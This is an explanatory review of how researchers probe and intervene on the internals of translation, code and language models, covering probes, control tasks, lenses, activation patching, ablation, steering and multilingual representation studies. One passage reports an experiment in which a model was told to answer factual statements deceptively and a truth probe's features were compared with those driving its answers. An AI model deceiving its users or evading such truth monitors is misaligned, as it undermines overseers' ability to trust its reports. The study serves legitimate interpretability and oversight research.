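# How researchers read meaning inside translation, code and language models

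## Three senses of meaning and the tools for reading them

Neural networks that translate, write code or hold conversations compute with numbers. The network converts each piece of a text into a long list of numbers, then transforms these lists through layers of arithmetic until the last list determines which word comes out. No programmer decides what the lists in between stand for. They take whatever form lets the network match its training examples. The field of interpretability tries to work out what they stand for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to the 1980s and earlier, but the study of language inside networks took a settled form only between about 2015 and 2019, when researchers began training small classifiers on the internal numbers of translation systems and other language networks to see whether they could recover a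 word's part of speech or tense. Researchers have since applied the same methods to models that write programs and to chat models, and "meaning" now refers to more than one thing.

### Tokens, layers and two kinds of model

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common way of choosing the pieces, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the sequences that occur together most often. Because the merges are based on frequency, the pieces need not follow grammar. In *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2019) give the examples of "shooting", which is split into "sho" and "oting", and "girlfriend", which is split into "gir", "l" and "friend".

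Each token gets a vector of numbers, its hidden state, and every layer of the network revises that vector. GPT-2 small, a public OpenAI model that remains a favourite for experiments, has twelve layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. It is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A transformer layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small, move information from some token positions to others. Feed-forward blocks then work on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there:

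h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + feedforward_ℓ

The hidden state h_ℓ after layer ℓ is therefore the original token vector plus everything the heads and blocks have added so far. Because the state is a sum, researchers can remove one contribution or swap it for another.

According to the Anthropic paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector at the first layer holds little more than its token's identity. By the last layer, the vector determines the prediction. Multiplying the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, W_U, gives one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

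Classic translation models have an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the whole source sentence and produces a hidden state for each source token. The decoder then writes the translation token by token, using attention to draw on those hidden states. (Early versions used recurrent networks, which pass a vector along the sentence from word to word, but the terms "layer" and "hidden state" apply to them too.) The encoder's output is an obvious place to look for the meaning of a sentence, since all the decoder's information about the source comes from there.

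GPT-2 and the chat models that followed it have no such border. They have a single stack of layers that predicts the next token from the tokens before it. The same hidden states have to hold what the text has conveyed so far and prepare what comes next. Researchers have to choose which layer and token to examine, and their choice can affect what they find.

### One function, three meanings

Consider a short function in Python:

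```
def sort_ascending(numbers):
    return sorted(numbers, reverse=True)
```

The function's name describes a sort from smallest to largest, but its body sorts from largest to smallest, so it turns [3, 1, 2] into [3, 2, 1].

If someone translates the function into JavaScript, or rewrites it for French colleagues with "croissant" in the name, a faithful translator keeps both what the name describes and what the body does, even though the two contradict each other. In this first sense, meaning is whatever a good translation preserves. The ground truth is a collection of paired texts that people have written or accepted as equivalents. Such pairs are plentiful for the larger languages, but they are loose evidence because a sentence has many acceptable translations and a pair shows that two texts match without specifying what content they share.

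The second sense of meaning is what the function does when it runs. The function's name doesn't affect this. If it were renamed "banana", it would still turn [3, 1, 2] into [3, 2, 1]. Researchers can determine this meaning by running the program on as many inputs as they need and recording the value of every variable after every step. They can't determine the meaning of ordinary sentences as exactly, which is a large part of why code appeals to them for this kind of research.

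The third sense of meaning is the author's purpose, which the function's two lines don't settle. The author most likely wanted an ascending sort and left in "reverse=True" by mistake, but may have wanted a descending sort and copied the name from a neighbouring function. Documentation, tests or the author's own account would help, though any of these can also be wrong. Researchers often avoid this problem by setting the purpose themselves, for instance by instructing a model to pursue some goal, but then they know for certain only what the instruction was.

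In ordinary code the three senses usually agree, since most functions with "ascending" in their names do sort in ascending order. This makes experiments harder to interpret, because a classifier that only detects the word "ascending" will look the same on ordinary code as one that tracks behaviour or purpose.

### Probes, and what their accuracy can hide

Belinkov and colleagues set out the usual procedure in three steps: train the model, run it on text and save the hidden states, then train a classifier to predict some property from those hidden states. The classifier is the probe. In its simplest, linear form it computes

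softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state of one token, W is a matrix of weights with one row for each possible label, and b is a list of offsets. For English parts of speech in a common scheme of 45 tags, W has 45 rows. Each row, multiplied with h, yields a score for one tag, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b until the correct tags come out as probable on sentences that people have labelled by hand. The model under study stays frozen throughout. The researcher then counts how often the probe's top choice is right on sentences it did not train on.

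A probe can score well even if the network has not learned parts of speech. If the hidden state identified only the word, a probe could still learn, one word at a time, that "the" is a determiner and "dog" a noun. It would score well because most words nearly always take the same tag. The knowledge of grammar would then be in W, learned from the labelled sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue more generally in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that, as long as the hidden states lose no information about the text, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any labelling.

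Their remedy is a control task. The researcher randomly assigns one of the 45 tags to each word in the vocabulary, then relabels the whole corpus to match. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it is labelled an adverb everywhere it appears. Nothing about English predicts these labels, so a probe can get them right only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied the same method to part-of-speech data.

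Hewitt and Liang tried several probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Three of their results for parts of speech, in per cent, show what the subtraction does:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units scores almost as well on nonsense tags, so its 97.3 is poor evidence about ELMo. ELMo may still contain the information, since the hidden states are the same in all three rows, but this probe is a bad way to find out. The result was starker on a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one large hidden layer got 92.3 per cent right on the real task and 93.0 per cent on the random version.

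The choice of measure can also change which layer of a model seems to encode parts of speech better. Linear probes are slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but their selectivity is higher on the second, by a wider margin (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to tell apart.

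*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for removing ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so a solver can do no better than memorise each word's tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that control accuracy reflects the probe alone by replacing the trained network with one whose weights are random. Accuracy fell substantially, so it depends on the network too. Selectivity therefore compares two uses of the same hidden states and does not cleanly measure how much the probe contributed.

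Giving each word a random label is a suitable control for properties of words, but Belinkov notes in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that it is much less clear how to build the equivalent for a property of a whole sentence. This limitation matters for the study of programs and purposes, because what a program does is not a property of any word in it. Work on robot programs has had to use a different control, which assigns alternative meanings to the program's instructions. Two other precautions carry over more easily. One is to train the same probe on a network with random weights, since Belinkov notes that a probe can recover a significant amount of information even from that network's hidden states. The other is to keep the probe simple, although some researchers favor the reverse, arguing that only the most powerful probe gives a full estimate of the information present. Their argument is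 sound for measuring how much information exists, but less helpful for finding out what the network has worked out for itself.

### The logit lens

One way to avoid training a probe is to borrow a piece of the model. At the last layer, multiplying the hidden state by W_U gives the logits for the next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix too early:

logits_ℓ = W_U h_ℓ

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at layer ℓ, as though the network had stopped there. The method uses no labelled data and adds no new weights, so there is nothing to memorise. It may work because each layer only adds to the running sum, so the vector can keep roughly the same format from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model that processes the sequence A B C A B. The token C, which continues the pattern, might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and rank first by the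 final layer.

The format does not always stay the same across layers. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B. An uninterpretable result in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer holds nothing meaningful. The paper's own method, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer. The more recent Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replaces the layers that the logit lens skips with an estimate of how a small change in h_ℓ affects the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and over later positions in the text. It ranks the tokens that a hidden state tends to make the model produce, immediately or later. All these lenses return single tokens, so they work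 best when a common word names the thing of interest.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Probes and lenses leave the model's computation alone. The remaining tools interfere with it.

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Swap the two names throughout and it should continue with "John". In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the first sentence and saves an internal value, such as the output of one attention head. During a run on the second sentence, the researcher puts the saved value in place of the model's own and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The measure is how far the preference between the two names moves:

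M = log p(Mary) − log p(John)

effect = M(patched run) − M(unpatched run)

M is also the difference between the two names' logits, because softmax divides by the same total for both names. If M is −3.7 in the unpatched second run and +3.7 in the first, a patch that raises M to zero in the second run recovers half the gap.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, ran experiments of this kind on GPT-2 small with sixteen names. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt, with an average M of 3.73, which makes the right name about 42 times as probable. When Munigety patched the heads one at a time, a single head in layer 9 recovered 1.02 of the gap. Individual scores need not add up to one, since other heads push the opposite way, including one in layer 10 with a strongly negative score. Patching locates a contribution precisely but gives much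 less insight into what it consists of, because the copied value includes everything else it encodes.

Ablation removes something instead of replacing it with a value from another run. The researcher can set a component's output to zero or to its average, or can delete one direction from the hidden state. In amnesic probing the direction comes from a probe. If w is the probe's weight vector for some property, then

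h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the hidden state with its component along w taken out. In practice researchers train a new probe on what is left and repeat, because the same information can lie along several directions. If the model's performance then drops, it was relying on something they removed.

An ablation that changes nothing may have removed something useless, or something for which the model has a backup. Munigety also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features responded very strongly to one particular name. Removing one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.7, in the direction its selectivity predicted, so it did contribute. Yet with fifteen such features removed at once, the model still got 98 per cent of the prompts right, so it evidently had other ways to get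 the names.

Steering adds a vector v to the hidden state while the model generates text, with a number α to set the strength:

h̃ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average hidden state over examples of one behaviour, such as refusing a request, minus the average over examples of its opposite, such as complying. A probe's weight vector can also be used as v. If the output shifts as predicted, that is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour. Barez and colleagues caution that a steering vector found on one set of texts may fail on another, and that it may work by disturbing several things at once. Successful steering also doesn't show whether the model relies on that direction when it isn't being steered.

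### Decodable information and information the model uses

A property is decodable if an external tool, such as a probe, can recover it from the model's hidden states. The model uses the property if changing it inside the model changes the output in the predicted way. Belinkov observes that early probing work largely assumed that models use the properties probes can decode. But a probe is trained separately from the model, and its score doesn't depend on what the model later does with the hidden state.

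Experiments from 2026 show how wide the gap can be between what a probe recovers from a model and what the model answers. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), language models answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. When the evidence in the prompt conflicted with common sense, a linear probe recovered the answer that fitted the evidence with an accuracy of about 0.97, while the models' own answers were right about half the time, no better than chance. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looked only at trials in which the model had picked the wrong candidate. A probe on the last layer still recovered the right one 74 per cent of the time in one setting, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The models may not have worked out these answers themselves, because a trained probe can combine information that the model never combined. Linear probes limit how much of this can happen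 but do not rule it out.

Interventions test more directly whether a network uses the information that probes find. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a network that solves Sudoku and maze puzzles. Linear probes recovered the puzzles' constraints from its hidden states, but deleting the directions the probes had found did about as little damage as deleting random ones. Replacing whole hidden states had much larger effects. So the network relied on its hidden states to solve the puzzles, but not noticeably on the directions the probes had found.

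In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared the features that an existing truth probe relies on with those that affect the model's answers. They told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual statements deceptively with "True" or "False", and used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden states on which the probe works into 16,384 features. They ranked these features by alignment with the probe's weights, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each one. The top 200 on the two lists had 22 features in common, where chance would give two or three. Removing features that were on both lists flipped between 13 and 27 per cent of the answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that only the probe favoured flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent. The probe's output, however, changed far more when they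 removed the probe-only features than when they removed the shared ones.

The 27 per cent is the top of a range. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half, the gap shrank: removing the shared features flipped 12 per cent of answers, against 8.5 per cent for the probe's private features and 1 per cent for random ones. The private features therefore also affected the answers. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and 4 flipped the other way, so removing the shared features tilted the model towards "False" without making it more honest. The experiment supports the modest claim that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which features drive the answer.

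Researchers use probes and lenses to study what information can be decoded from a model's hidden states, and patching, ablation and steering to study what information the model uses. They increasingly combine the two kinds of tool. For example, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) uses "causal probing" to mean changing a property in the hidden state and checking whether the next token also changes.

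The sorting function shows why both are necessary. When a model processes `sort_ascending` with its reversed body, a probe would almost certainly recover "ascending" from the hidden states, because the word is in the name. Another probe might recover "descending" from the same hidden states. Neither probe's accuracy would show which information the model uses to answer when a user asks what the function returns for [3, 1, 2]. To find out, a researcher could run the same body under a neutral name, copy the hidden states at the name's tokens from one run into the other, and see whether the relative probabilities of [3, 2, 1] and [1, 2, 3] change.

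## The first probes of translation models, for grammar and word sense

A neural translation system trains on pairs of sentences in two languages, and nobody teaches it grammar. It picks up anything it learns about nouns, tenses or plurals because that helps it translate. This made translation systems a good early subject for probes, because any grammatical information in their hidden states had to come from the sentence pairs alone.

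In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) looked for information about morphology, the way a word's form reflects its grammatical role. They trained systems on TED talk transcripts to translate from Arabic, German, French and Czech into English, and from Arabic into Hebrew and German. The encoder and decoder each had two recurrent layers, and every hidden state had 500 numbers. They then trained a probe to predict each source word's tag from its hidden state.

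They used two kinds of tag, the part of speech and a full morphological tag, which combines all the grammatical features that the word's form expresses. For instance, the full tag of the German verb "empfängt" ("receives") marks it as finite, third person, singular, present and indicative. The Arabic data had 42 parts of speech and 1,969 full tags.

In Arabic-to-English translation, the probe identified 89.6 per cent of parts of speech correctly when an automatic tagger had supplied the labels, and 80.3 per cent when people had. Accuracy rose to 95.4 and 93.7 per cent with systems that built each word from its letters. On full tags, the letter-based system reached 81.7 per cent, not far below the 84.1 per cent of a tool built for tagging Arabic. Letters help because Arabic expresses much of its grammar through prefixes and suffixes, such as the definite article "Al-". The gain was largest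 for words that had not occurred in training.

The probe had a hidden layer of 500 units, and Hewitt and Liang later showed how much a probe of that kind can memorise. Belinkov and colleagues also tried a linear probe, which gave lower accuracy but similar trends.

The finding that attracted most attention was that the first layer's hidden states gave better predictions than the raw word vectors below or the second layer above. For German full tags, the word vectors scored 87.6 per cent, the first layer 89.5 and the second 88.7. Yet the second layer improved the translations. In the Arabic–Hebrew system it added 1.1 points of BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human's. Belinkov and colleagues guessed that the first layer deals more with the structure of words and the second more with their meaning.

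### A result that changed

The first version of the 2017 paper also reported that the decoder learned very little about word structure. Belinkov and colleagues later reissued the paper with very different numbers for the decoder:

| Translation | Part-of-speech accuracy, first version (%) | Reissued version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic | 43.9 | 86.7 |
| English to German | 53.6 | 94.3 |
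| English to Czech | 36.3 | 71.9 |
| German to English | 53.3 | 93.3 |
| French to English | 54.1 | 94.4 |

The old numbers are still in the appendix, but are now described as the accuracy of predicting the *next* word's tag from the current word's hidden state. Belinkov and colleagues give no reason for the change. Most likely, the original experiment had paired each hidden state with the label of the word after it.

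In the new figures, removing attention lowers the English–Arabic decoder's score slightly, from 86.7 to 85.5 per cent, and the encoder's much more, from 89.6 to 74.1. The first version had reported that removing attention raised the decoder's score from 43.9 to 50.4. This seemed to confirm its explanation for the decoder's low scores, which was that a decoder with access to the source sentence through attention might not need to represent its own words well. Belinkov's doctoral thesis, *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* (2018), uses the new figures and concludes that encoder and decoder differ little. The encoder results, on which most later work built, did not change between versions.

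Any probe's score depends on which hidden state the researcher matches with which label. Here, a shift of one position would be enough to make an informative decoder seem to contain almost no information.

### Semantic tags and the two uses of "herself"

To test the guess about meaning, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, needed labels that said more about meaning than parts of speech do. They used semantic tags, a scheme that Bjerva, Plank and Bos had introduced in 2016. A semantic tag names the class of meaning a word has in its sentence. Compare:

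- Sarah bought herself a book.
- Sarah herself bought a book.

"Herself" is a pronoun in both "Sarah bought herself a book" and "Sarah herself bought a book". In the first sentence it shows who the book was for, and its tag is "reflexive". In the second it stresses that Sarah did the buying, and its tag is "emphasizing". A translator has to notice the difference because, as Belinkov points out, the Spanish for the first sentence is "Sarah se compró un libro" and for the second "Sarah misma compró un libro".

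The scheme has 66 tags in 13 groups. It separates "this" from "that", and "every" from "some" and "no". A comma gets one tag when it joins items and another when it introduces a description of what came before. Nouns for roles, such as "boxer", have a different tag from nouns for concepts, such as "wheel", because one thing can have several roles but can't be two different concepts.

This time the systems translated from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Spanish or Russian. They had four-layer encoders and trained on two million sentences from United Nations documents. Belinkov and colleagues compared the probes with a simple lookup, which gives every word the tag it has most often in the training data, and with a network of the same general design trained directly on tagging. The layer scores below are averages over the five target languages:

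| Source of the prediction | Part of speech (%) | Semantic tag (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup of each word's commonest tag | 92.0 | 82.0 |
| Word vectors (layer 0) | 87.9 | 81.8 |
| Layer 1 | 92.0 | 87.8 |
| Layer 2 | 91.7 | 87.4 |
| Layer 3 | 91.8 | 87.6 |
| Layer 4 | 91.9 | 88.2 |
| Network trained directly on tagging | 95.6 | 91.4 |

The semantic results are more impressive because the probes beat the lookup by about six points, so the hidden states must contain some information about how a word is used in its sentence. For parts of speech, the probes only equal the lookup, and the 92 per cent figure is misleading without that baseline.

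The results on these tags are weak evidence that lower layers hold grammar and higher layers hold meaning, the finding for which this work is often cited. Averaged over languages, the part-of-speech score falls by a tenth of a point between the first layer and the fourth, and the semantic score rises by four tenths. The first layer was best for parts of speech when the system translated into Arabic, Russian or Chinese, but the fourth was best for Spanish and French. The semantic gain from the first layer to the fourth was statistically significant for every target language except Chinese. Encoders that read the sentence in both directions showed the same pattern slightly more clearly, with the part-of-speech score falling from 93.3 to 92.8 and the semantic score rising from 91.3 to 91.9.

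The breakdown by type of tag is better evidence. The fourth layer helped most with words that connect parts of a sentence. In "he was not eligible to run because he holds U.S. citizenship", the probe on layer 1 tagged "because" as a kind of preposition, while the probe on layer 4 correctly tagged it as introducing a clause. To get this right, the encoder has to use information from a fair stretch of the sentence. Layer 1 gave better results for words expressing necessity, possibility and negation. There are only a few of these words ("must", "may", "not"), and they are mostly unambiguous, so a probe can memorise them.

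### From words to relations between words

Even perfect semantic tags don't show how the words in a sentence relate to each other. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words with the same tags. In a 2019 study, Belinkov and colleagues also probed for these relations. They joined the hidden states of two related words, such as a verb and its subject, and trained a linear classifier to name the relation. One set of labels was syntactic (subject, object and so on) and another was semantic (who acts, who or what the action affects, where it happens). On the English semantic relations, the classifier was right about 80 per cent of the time, against 57 per cent for a baseline that used the most common labels. The task was easier than a full analysis of the sentence, because the researchers supplied the pairs of related words and the classifier only had to name the relation.

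Depth mattered much more for syntactic relations than for tagging. For some relations, such as those linking a main clause to a dependent one, accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points between layer 1 and layer 4. As the two words got further apart, accuracy fell by up to 25 points in the low layers but by less than five in the higher ones. So the higher layers seem to combine information from across the sentence, and I would put more weight on this than on the differences of a fraction of a point in tagging.

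Two comparisons help to rule out the possibility that any stack of layers would do the same. In networks with random weights, accuracy on syntactic relations dropped sharply after the first layer. In networks trained only to copy English sentences, the fourth layer scored around 80 per cent on those relations, compared with 88 for the translation systems, and was barely better than the lookup at semantic tags. These networks copied almost perfectly, with a BLEU score of 96.6, so copying a sentence evidently doesn't require much analysis of it.

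Relations between words reveal more than tags do about a sentence's content, but not about its purpose. "The door is open" can be an invitation or a complaint, and in both cases every word has the same tag and every pair of words the same relation. In terms of the three senses of meaning, these probes test for some of what a good translation requires. Their labels don't cover purpose, so even a perfect score couldn't show whether the encoder represents it.

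### How much the target language matters

In 2017 Belinkov and colleagues found that an encoder's hidden states were most informative about Arabic word structure when the system translated Arabic into English, which has little morphology. The states were less informative when it translated into German and least informative for Hebrew, even though Hebrew is the most closely related to Arabic and has similar grammar. The researchers suggested that translation into English was easier, and that the better system had developed better representations.

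The target language mattered less with more training data. In the semantic tagging study, which used about ten times as many sentences, Belinkov and colleagues found differences of only around half a point between target languages, apart from slightly lower scores for Chinese. When they cut the training data to 200,000 sentences, differences of one to two points reappeared.

Bisazza and Tump (2018), in *The Lazy Encoder*, disputed the 2017 finding. They argued that the differences were very small and possibly not significant, and that combining all of a word's grammar into one tag hid the results for individual features. So they trained systems from French into Italian, German and English, and probed separately for tense, number and gender.

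Bisazza and Tump also fixed a weakness in the probing. A word always has the same raw vector, so a probe can memorise its label if the word appears in both the training and the test sentences. They showed this by giving a meaningless label to a random half of the vocabulary. A linear probe on the word vectors predicted the label with 86 per cent accuracy, and a non-linear one with 98 per cent. They therefore tested each probe only on words it had not been trained on. Probes on the raw word vectors then did no better than always guessing the most common answer, even for frequent words. Probes on the encoder's recurrent layer still did clearly better on all three features, so the encoder was extracting grammatical information from context.

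The target language strongly affected how well gender could be decoded, but barely affected tense or number. French gender was easiest to decode when the system translated into Italian, where nouns often have the same gender as in French, followed by German and then English, which barely marks gender. To check whether this was just because Italian and French are related, Bisazza and Tump removed gender from the Italian side by putting every word into its masculine form. Translation quality rose slightly, but the accuracy for French gender dropped sharply. An encoder seems to represent a grammatical feature mainly to the extent that translation requires it.

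### Changing the tense of a translation

None of these probes shows that the translation system uses the information they detect. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues tested this in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) by changing single neurons and observing the effect on the output. Each neuron is one of the 500 numbers in a hidden state of the encoder's top layer.

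Their first problem was finding neurons worth changing. They reasoned that if a property matters for translation, separately trained systems should all come to represent it. They trained 18 networks, three for each of five target languages and three that copied English, and scored each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in any other network:

score(i) = max |ρ(x_i, x_j)|, over all neurons j in the other networks

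Here x_i is the neuron's value on each word of a text and ρ is the ordinary correlation coefficient. The method uses no grammatical labels. To check that it picked out important neurons, Bau and colleagues set some of them to zero in an English–Spanish system. Zeroing the 50 top-ranked neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by two or three.

Many of the top neurons had little to do with grammar. One mostly tracked the word's position in the sentence. Others were easy to interpret grammatically. In an English–Arabic system, one neuron tended to be positive on present-tense verbs ("recognizes", "recalls") and negative on past-tense ones, including irregular forms such as "held". It was also wrongly, though weakly, positive on plural nouns like "videos", presumably because of the final "s". Networks translating into French and Spanish had neurons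 that behaved similarly. The match was weaker for Chinese, which usually doesn't mark tense, and weakest for the networks that only copied English.

To control translations, Bau and colleagues chose neurons in a different way, this time with labels. They matched each English word with its counterpart in the translation and looked for the neurons that best predicted the counterpart's tense, number or gender. Then they overwrote those neurons on the English word with the value

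α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average on words with the property they wanted to remove, say past tense, and μ₂ its average on words with the property they wanted instead. With β = −1, the neuron gets exactly the average value for the new property, and more negative values of β exaggerate it. The decoder then wrote its translation from the altered hidden states. A trial succeeded if the word's counterpart came out with the new property. These are the best rates for English to Spanish:

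| Change | Neurons altered | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Past to present tense | 1 | 67 |
| Present to past tense | 1 | 49 |
| Number | 5 | 37 |
| Gender | 5 | 21 |

Changing a single neuron out of 500 had a strong effect on tense. Of 1,225 past-tense words, 820 came out in the present and only 85 stayed in the past. Most of the rest lost their tense altogether. Translation quality fell by about two BLEU points. These rates are somewhat inflated because they come from the best strength of change that Bau and colleagues tried, but an effect this large is good evidence that the system uses the neuron.

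Gender was the hardest to control, and altering more than five neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues conjecture that number and gender are spread over more neurons than tense is. That may be right, but two other reasons are likely. The first is that English nouns have no grammatical gender, so an encoder that reads English has little gender to represent. Consistent with this, Bisazza and Tump found that gender is the feature encoders represent least reliably. The second is that most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender. Changing a verb from past to present doesn't require a different verb, but to change the gender of "las partes interesadas" ("the interested parties"), the system had to use a different noun, the masculine "partidos", which usually means political parties.

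### What held up in later models

Researchers soon moved from recurrent translation systems to transformers and to models trained on plain text. Belinkov and colleagues reviewed the early comparisons in 2019. The basic finding held for the newer models. Simple classifiers on the hidden states of BERT, a Google transformer that learns by filling in missing words, and of similar models matched the best systems of the time on many grammatical tasks. But translation no longer stood out as a training task. Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that language models beat translation systems on parts of speech, although other work by Belinkov's group found that language models did worse on semantic tags.

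The layer pattern held only loosely. Raganato and Tiedemann (2018) found parts of speech in the lower layers of transformer translation systems and semantic tags in the higher ones. But Liu and colleagues (2019) found that the most useful layer overall was the first in recurrent models and one of the middle layers in transformers. Models from those years, all tiny by the standards of 2026, generally captured local grammar in early layers and wider context in later ones. The exact layer depends on the network's design and, as Hewitt and Liang's results for ELMo showed, on how it is measured.

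Belinkov and colleagues described their evidence as correlational and wrote that it was unclear whether a translation system relies on the properties their probes had found. They pointed to the neuron experiments of Bau and colleagues as one way to find out.

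## The search for a shared meaning space in multilingual translation models

Each system in the early probing studies translated from one language into one other. A company offering a hundred languages would need almost 10,000 such systems, or about 200 if it routed everything through English. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, showed that a single network could translate between many pairs of languages. They kept the design of Google's existing system and added a marker for the target language at the start of each source sentence. All the languages shared one encoder, one decoder and one vocabulary of word pieces.

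The network could also translate between languages that it had never seen paired, which researchers call zero-shot translation. Johnson and colleagues tested this on Portuguese to Spanish:

| System | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot, after training on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish | 21.6 |
| Zero-shot, after training on those two directions and their reverses | 24.8 |
| Two separate systems, translating through English | 30.9 |
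| One system trained directly on Portuguese–Spanish pairs | 31.5 |

Zero-shot translation worked less well for unrelated languages. From Spanish to Japanese it scored 9.1, against 18.0 through English.

The Google team had not expected the second system in the table to beat the first. Training on Spanish to English and English to Portuguese had improved translation from Portuguese to Spanish. Johnson and colleagues believed this was possible only because the network had learned a form of interlingua, a representation of meaning shared across languages. But at least part of the gain has a more ordinary explanation. In training, the system with two directions always translated Portuguese into English and English into Spanish, so it did not need the marker to determine the output language. The system with four directions did need it, because English could become either Spanish or Portuguese.

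### Clusters in a picture

To look for an interlingua more directly, Johnson and colleagues took a network trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They collected 74 sentences in all three languages and had the network translate each version into the other two. At every step of a translation, the decoder receives a context vector, which is an attention-weighted sum of the encoder's hidden states. The 444 translations produced 9,978 context vectors, which the researchers plotted as points in a picture using t-SNE.

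Points from the same sentence mostly clustered together, whatever the source and target language. One cluster contained only translations of "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude." Johnson and colleagues saw the clustering as strong visual evidence of a shared representation.

How strong it is depends on what t-SNE preserves. The method first turns the distances between the original vectors into probabilities of being neighbours. For points i and j at distance d_ij,

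p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

where the sum runs over all the other points, and the method chooses σ_i so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points in two or three dimensions so that a similar set of probabilities, computed from the picture, matches these as closely as possible.

Adding the same constant C to every squared distance doesn't change the picture, because the top of the fraction and every term in the bottom shrink by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this fact to prove that nobody can infer the strength of clustering from a t-SNE picture. Suppose that vectors from the same sentence are 1 unit apart and vectors from different sentences are 3 units apart. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes them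 from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009, so the distances are now 31.6 and 31.8. The clusters have almost disappeared from the data, but t-SNE draws them exactly as before.

The order of the distances does survive. The Google picture is therefore reasonable evidence that a context vector's nearest neighbours tend to come from translations of the same sentence. It says little about how much of each vector the languages have in common. The neighbours may also be close for reasons other than meaning. The stratosphere sentence contains two figures that probably look the same in all three languages, and Johnson and colleagues themselves point out that Japanese and Korean text shares many word pieces through numbers, names and dates. (Two of the Google team knew the method's traps well. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use T-SNE Effectively*, warned readers that the size of a cluster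 means nothing.)

The Google paper also includes a less clear case, a network trained on Portuguese→English and English→Spanish. In a picture of its vectors, many of the zero-shot translations sat in a large region of their own. Johnson and colleagues then measured distances between the original vectors, which is better evidence than the picture. Zero-shot translations tended to have lower BLEU scores the further their context vectors were from those of the same translation in a trained direction (correlation −0.42).

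### Comparing languages with SVCCA

Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale*, replaced the picture with a score. They studied a Google network that translated 102 languages to and from English, and they had nearly 3,000 test sentences that existed in every language. Their method was singular value canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA. To compare French with German, for example, it works as follows:

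1. Run the French sentences through the encoder and average the hidden states of each sentence's tokens. This gives a table with one row per sentence. Make a second table from the German versions, in the same order.
2. In each table, find the directions along which the rows vary most (this is the singular value decomposition). Keep enough of them to account for 99 per cent of the variance and drop the rest, which are mostly noise.
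3. Find one direction in the French table and one in the German table such that the sentences' positions along the two correlate as strongly as possible. Then find the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and continue until one table has no directions left.
4. Average the correlations. A score of 1 means that a linear formula can convert either table into the other.

SVCCA measures whether the encoder distinguishes between sentences in the same way in both languages. The score can be high even when a French sentence and its German translation have very different vectors. If four sentences lie at 1, 2, 3 and 4 along a French direction and their translations lie at 102, 104, 106 and 108 along a German one, the correlation is perfect, although no sentence is near its translation. An interlingua would score 1, but so would two separate codes with a simple conversion between them.

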